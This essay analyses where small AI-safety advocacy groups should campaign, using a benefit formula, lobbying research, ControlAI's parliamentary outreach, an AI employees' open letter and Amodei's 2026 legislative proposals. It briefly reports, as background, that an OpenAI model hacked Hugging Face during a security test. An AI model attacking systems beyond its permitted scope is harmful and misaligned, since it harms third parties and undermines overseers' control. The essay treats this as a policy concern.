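A small group could spend most of a year drafting a statute with well-chosen triggers and reviews, and then watch it lapse in committee. In the same year it might persuade an agency to start a testing programme, which the next president could cancel. A short formula shows what the choice depends on:

V = p × e × (1 − exp(−h(H − L))) / h

V is the expected benefit of the campaign, p is the chance that the government adopts the measure, and e is the benefit for each year the measure is in force. L is the delay in years before the measure takes effect, and h is the yearly rate of repeal. H is the number of years in which the measure could still change the outcome. If L is longer than H, the measure arrives too late and V is zero.

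The values in this example are invented. An executive measure has p = 0.4, L = 0.25 and h = 0.5, so it is fairly likely to happen, would happen quickly and would be easy to repeal. A statute has p = 0.1, L = 2.5 and h = 0.05.

| Years that matter (H) | Executive measure, e = 1 | Statute, e = 1 | Statute, e = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
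| 20 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 3.50 |

Over three years, the executive measure is worth about twelve times as much as a statute with the same yearly benefit. The statute is worth more only over periods longer than about 13 years. That threshold falls to about 5 years if the statute's yearly benefit is three times as large, perhaps because it binds companies that an agency could only ask to cooperate.

The result also depends heavily on the repeal rates. The gap assumed here is tenfold, but Lewis found only a twofold gap among American agencies. If the executive measure's repeal rate were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the measure would be worth about 3.4 over 20 years, and a statute with the same yearly benefit would never catch up. The higher rate fits something like Biden's short-lived reporting duty for AI companies, while the lower rate fits an office whose users would complain if it closed. A group that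 works on the executive should therefore look for measures with such users.

### Why AI timelines matter so much

People who expect AI to surpass humans within a few years will put H at two or three, which favours the executive, while those who expect decades of gradual progress will favour statutes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to advance. Two advocates who agree about the danger and every institution can therefore still choose different venues.

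In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that another year or two of progress at the established rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act. On that timeline, with H = 2, the statute in the example is worth nothing. Amodei was nevertheless asking for a federal law by November.

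That is consistent if he thinks Congress could act faster than usual. If the statute took one year instead of two and a half and had three times the yearly benefit, it would be worth 0.57 over three years, close to the executive measure's 0.60. He may also put H later than the arrival of very capable AI, because a law on testing could matter most in the years just after that.

Most groups do not know H. A group that thinks H is equally likely to be 3 or 20 years can average the two rows. The average is 0.70 for the executive measure and 0.61 for the statute, though the statute's figure rises to 1.82 if it does three times as much good each year. So uncertainty about timelines is not a reason to give up on legislation.

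### What the formula omits

In the formula, p is the chance of adoption, but a group should count only the difference it makes to that chance. If a bill has a 60 per cent chance without the group and 61 per cent with it, p should be 0.01. A neglected committee can therefore be a better target than a famous bill that fifty organisations already support. The formula also leaves out effort, so V should be divided by the staff time each campaign needs. The value of e can be negative, for example if officials use a testing scheme to punish a critic.

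Executive pilots can prepare the way for statutes, as the Commerce Department's testing centre did for Obernolte's bill. If a successful pilot adds ten percentage points to the chance of a later statute, and the pilot has a 40 per cent chance of adoption, campaigning for the pilot raises the statute's chance by four points on average. Over 20 years that adds about 0.47 to the pilot's own 0.80, for a total of about 1.27, slightly above the statute's 1.17.

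A failed bill can also lead to a later law, as California's SB 1047 led to SB 53, and the formula does not include that benefit. Most failed bills do not lead to one, so advocates should not expect it.

### What research on lobbying has found

The broadest evidence on whether lobbying works comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which studied a random sample of 98 issues on which organisations had lobbied the American federal government. It identified 214 sides across these issues, counting everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side (Baumgartner, 2008, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*). The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides, gathered data on 2,221 major participants and followed the issues for four years (UNC Endeavors, a university magazine).

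About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. The system strongly favoured existing policy.

The finding about resources is encouraging for small groups, but it does not mean that money is useless. Rich and poor organisations often lobby on the same side, so the two sides' total resources can roughly balance. Existing policy may also reflect earlier victories by wealthy interests, which a four-year study would not record. According to a review from the Cato Institute, money at least helps groups enter the contest, and the concerns of poor people were absent from the congressional agenda. The interviews also predate super PACs, which began in 2010.

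The bias towards existing policy makes it easier to defend a law than to pass one. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Groups that opposed the moratorium only had to keep things as they were. Now that California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, defending them may be among the best uses of a small American advocacy group's time.

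Research on venue choice suggests that groups plan less than the formula assumes. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle 2003) traced how Canadian forest campaigners took their cause abroad. It found that venue shopping could be more experimental and less calculated than most scholars had thought, and that groups had reasons for choosing a venue besides winning the policy they wanted. The study covered only one case and did not count how often experiments succeeded.

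*Shopping in the political arena* draws on a survey of groups promoting charter schools in three American states, and reports that they preferred lawmakers who shared their views, but that most were also drawn to any venue already working on the issue. Limited resources reduced the number of venues they approached. A group that chooses an active venue doesn't have to create interest in the issue, but it will be one of many groups there.

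The order in which advocates act can matter too. Pralle's *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change* compares campaigns against lawn pesticides in Canada and the United States and attributes their different results partly to when advocates mobilised and changed venue. The Quebec town of Hudson restricted lawn pesticides in 1991, Canada's Supreme Court upheld its bylaw in 2001, and many other towns passed similar rules. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that federal law left towns free to regulate pesticides, but the industry then persuaded most states to take that power away before many towns had used it.

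### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has put most of its British effort into legislators. It began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. About three staff did this work. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

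ControlAI recruited most of its political supporters through meetings. Its staff held more than 160, and about half the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign signed afterwards. Members of the public on its mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures.

lgonza and the co-author compare the campaign with eight other British ones and rank it at or near the top for speed. The ranking depends on whom one counts. Thirty-two of the signatories sit in devolved legislatures, and about half of the other 93 are members of the House of Lords. That leaves roughly 46 MPs in 16 months, or three a month. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, more than twice the rate. It had well-connected leaders and a public that already favoured a referendum, however, so ControlAI's result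 is still impressive for three people with an unfamiliar cause.

The signatures have led to debates and proposals but no law. In a Lords debate in January, a peer urged ministers to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

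More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower action on national security risks.

The parliamentarians' letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and he has since said he wants one. The campaign may have helped, but the warning he quoted came from the AI Security Institute, an expert body inside the executive. The Institute may have achieved as much with one letter as the campaign had in two years, although Burnham might have paid less attention to it if so many parliamentarians had not already raised the subject.

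ControlAI's approach has spread to other countries. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) reports that its one staff member in Canada briefed more than 135 lawmakers between July 2025 and November 2026, and that over 40 parliamentarians there publicly support its statement. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) credits the organisation's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These are ControlAI's own accounts. They show that politicians will listen to a briefing on extinction, which many advocates had doubted, but not how many would vote for a costly law.

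### Putting specialists on the staff

Advocates can also place technical people inside government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science sent its first seven fellows to Congress in 1973 and later added placements in executive agencies. One early fellow, the physicist Rush Holt, was elected to the House in 1998 and repeatedly tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. One of its fellows, Christopher Soghoian, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office and stayed on as an adviser. In 2018, Wyden's investigation led the main American mobile carriers to promise, without any new law, to stop selling customers' locations to data brokers.

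Such examples show what a good placement can achieve, but they may not be typical, because the organisations that run fellowships publicise their successes. Some broader evidence suggests that staff matter. Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan found in 2017 that members of the House who had employed the same senior staff voted more alike, and were more similar in how effectively they legislated, than other members. This may be partly because offices hire people who already suit them.

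The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, agencies and think tanks. In 2023 *Politico* reported that its money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with existential risk, and that its fellows were working on AI policy in influential offices. Critics saw this as a way for one donor to set the agenda, but Horizon denied pushing one. A group has little control over what the people it places later recommend. That makes placements less useful to the group, though it is probably good for everyone else. Publishing who pays each fellow would partly address the criticism.

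The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours encourages people worried about AI to consider working in either Congress or the federal agencies. It says a congressional job can give a young person influence and contacts quickly, but the hours are long and the pay is modest, while agencies offer more room to specialise. It puts a lot of weight on personal fit, which is sensible for an individual, since an impatient generalist might achieve a great deal in a Senate office and very little in an agency's licensing division. But an organisation can't use this advice to work out which branch needs more people.

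An aide can improve many bills over several years, so placing one slightly raises p in the formula for all of them, including some nobody has thought of yet. But the aide's influence may end when the member they work for loses an election. A career official usually stays in post longer than the minister, though the minister can ignore her advice.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

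On the day the letter was published, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed it, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. These shares are small, but many of the signatories were senior, and the letter had had little time to circulate.

The letter asked for preparation and took no position on whether to slow down now, which let people with very different views sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, called it "softpedaling" because it referred to emerging risks rather than human extinction. Mowshowitz thought stronger wording would have lost important signatures. ControlAI's statement, which does mention extinction, suggests that politicians may accept more direct language than the letter's, although they have no employer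 in the industry to offend.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed building the pacing tools with the White House. Two months after the letter, the companies signed their voluntary accord there. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because the letter came soon after an OpenAI model had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. The letter also took little effort. A short public request may achieve more than a year of meetings when it comes from people whom officials already want to hear from, but few advocacy groups have 1,200 such people to sign one.

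The AI Futures Project, which published a plan for pacing AI internationally, concedes in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with domestic regulation may be good. That would move some of the work from diplomats to Congress.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the frontier. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

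David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but companies that make many small custom models cannot.

Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and 40 per cent of the revenue of one earning $50 million. But Amodei's outline is for frontier AI, and a law can exempt small companies, as New York's does. An exemption creates a different problem, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. The waiting period would probably slow the leading company more than its rivals, since the leader has the strongest model to deploy.

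Anthropic has an interest in the regulation Amodei proposes. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected that his earlier plan came from a company that was winning the race it proposed to regulate. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his renewed call was received coolly outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on the same day. Independent groups that agree with Amodei may therefore do better to present their own legislative text, with their own reasons, than to campaign for his. They should also be able to name a provision that Anthropic would dislike.

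### Parliamentary and presidential countries

In Britain, every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading, the first main debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*. Most backbenchers' bills run out of time, and often only those whose sponsors place high in a ballot get a real chance, as Parallel Parliament explains elsewhere. Sobel introduced his bill under a different procedure.

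AI companies have focused their effort on ministers, who hold the power. Official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. A small group cannot match that access, so recruiting backbenchers may be its best way of reaching ministers.

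The approach has worked before. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in May 2005, and 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the House of Commons, signed a motion supporting it. Eighteen months after the launch, the government announced its own bill, which became the Climate Change Act. But Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and a coalition of other organisations, and the public already knew about climate change. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs are about 7 per cent of the House.

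British campaigners should also assume a higher rate of repeal. In the invented example, a statute with a repeal rate above 0.125 would need a larger yearly benefit to ever overtake the executive measure. Support from several parties is the main protection against repeal. The Conservative Environment Network spent many years building a caucus of more than 130 MPs, and the 2024 election reduced it to 49.

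In the United States, where individual legislators make better sponsors, advocates can also attach a modest provision to a must-pass bill. Congress adopted both the 1992 nuclear test restriction and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act this way.

### When the government is hostile

ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described President Trump and Congress as in no hurry to act in September. Suppose the president's opposition cuts an executive measure's chance of adoption from 40 per cent to 2 per cent. The measure's value over three years then falls from 0.60 to 0.03, below the statute's 0.05, though a likely veto would reduce the statute's value too. A state law with a 30 per cent chance of adoption, a one-year delay, the same repeal rate as the statute and half the yearly benefit would be worth 0.29, more than either federal measure.

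For a five-person American group in December 2026, this suggests putting perhaps three people on state laws, partly to defend existing ones against federal preemption. A fourth could work with the committees that Democrats will control from January, which can hold hearings and summon witnesses even if no bill survives a veto. The fifth could keep in touch with specialists who remain in federal agencies. They still make technical decisions that the White House does not follow closely, and some will be there under the next president.

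Bills that cannot pass are of limited use in this period. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September, and employees of several AI companies supported it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill may make milder ones look moderate, but it could also lead Republicans to associate the whole subject with the left, which would lose votes that a later law will need.

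### In a sudden crisis

A disaster or near miss can raise the chance of adoption and shorten the delay in every venue. Suppose the executive measure's chance doubles to 0.8 and its delay falls to under three weeks, while the statute's chance rises to 0.3 and its delay falls to three months. The statute then overtakes the executive measure after about 6 years instead of 13. Legislation gains more because slowness was its main weakness, but the executive is still the better choice for anyone who thinks the next three years will be decisive.

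The summer of 2026 was a partial test of whether an alarming incident would make Congress act quickly, and an incident in which nobody died was evidently not enough. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, and in August Sanders demanded that the companies pause. The companies had signed a voluntary accord by the end of September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for regulation that month, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws.

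After a disaster worse than Covid-19, legislators would probably use whatever text was ready, as Britain did with its draft pandemic bill in 2020. With a few months' work, an advocacy group can prepare a bill that sets an expiry date for any emergency power, and get a legislator's staff to read it beforehand. The group should also decide in advance which powers it would oppose, because ministers will ask for them within days of the disaster.
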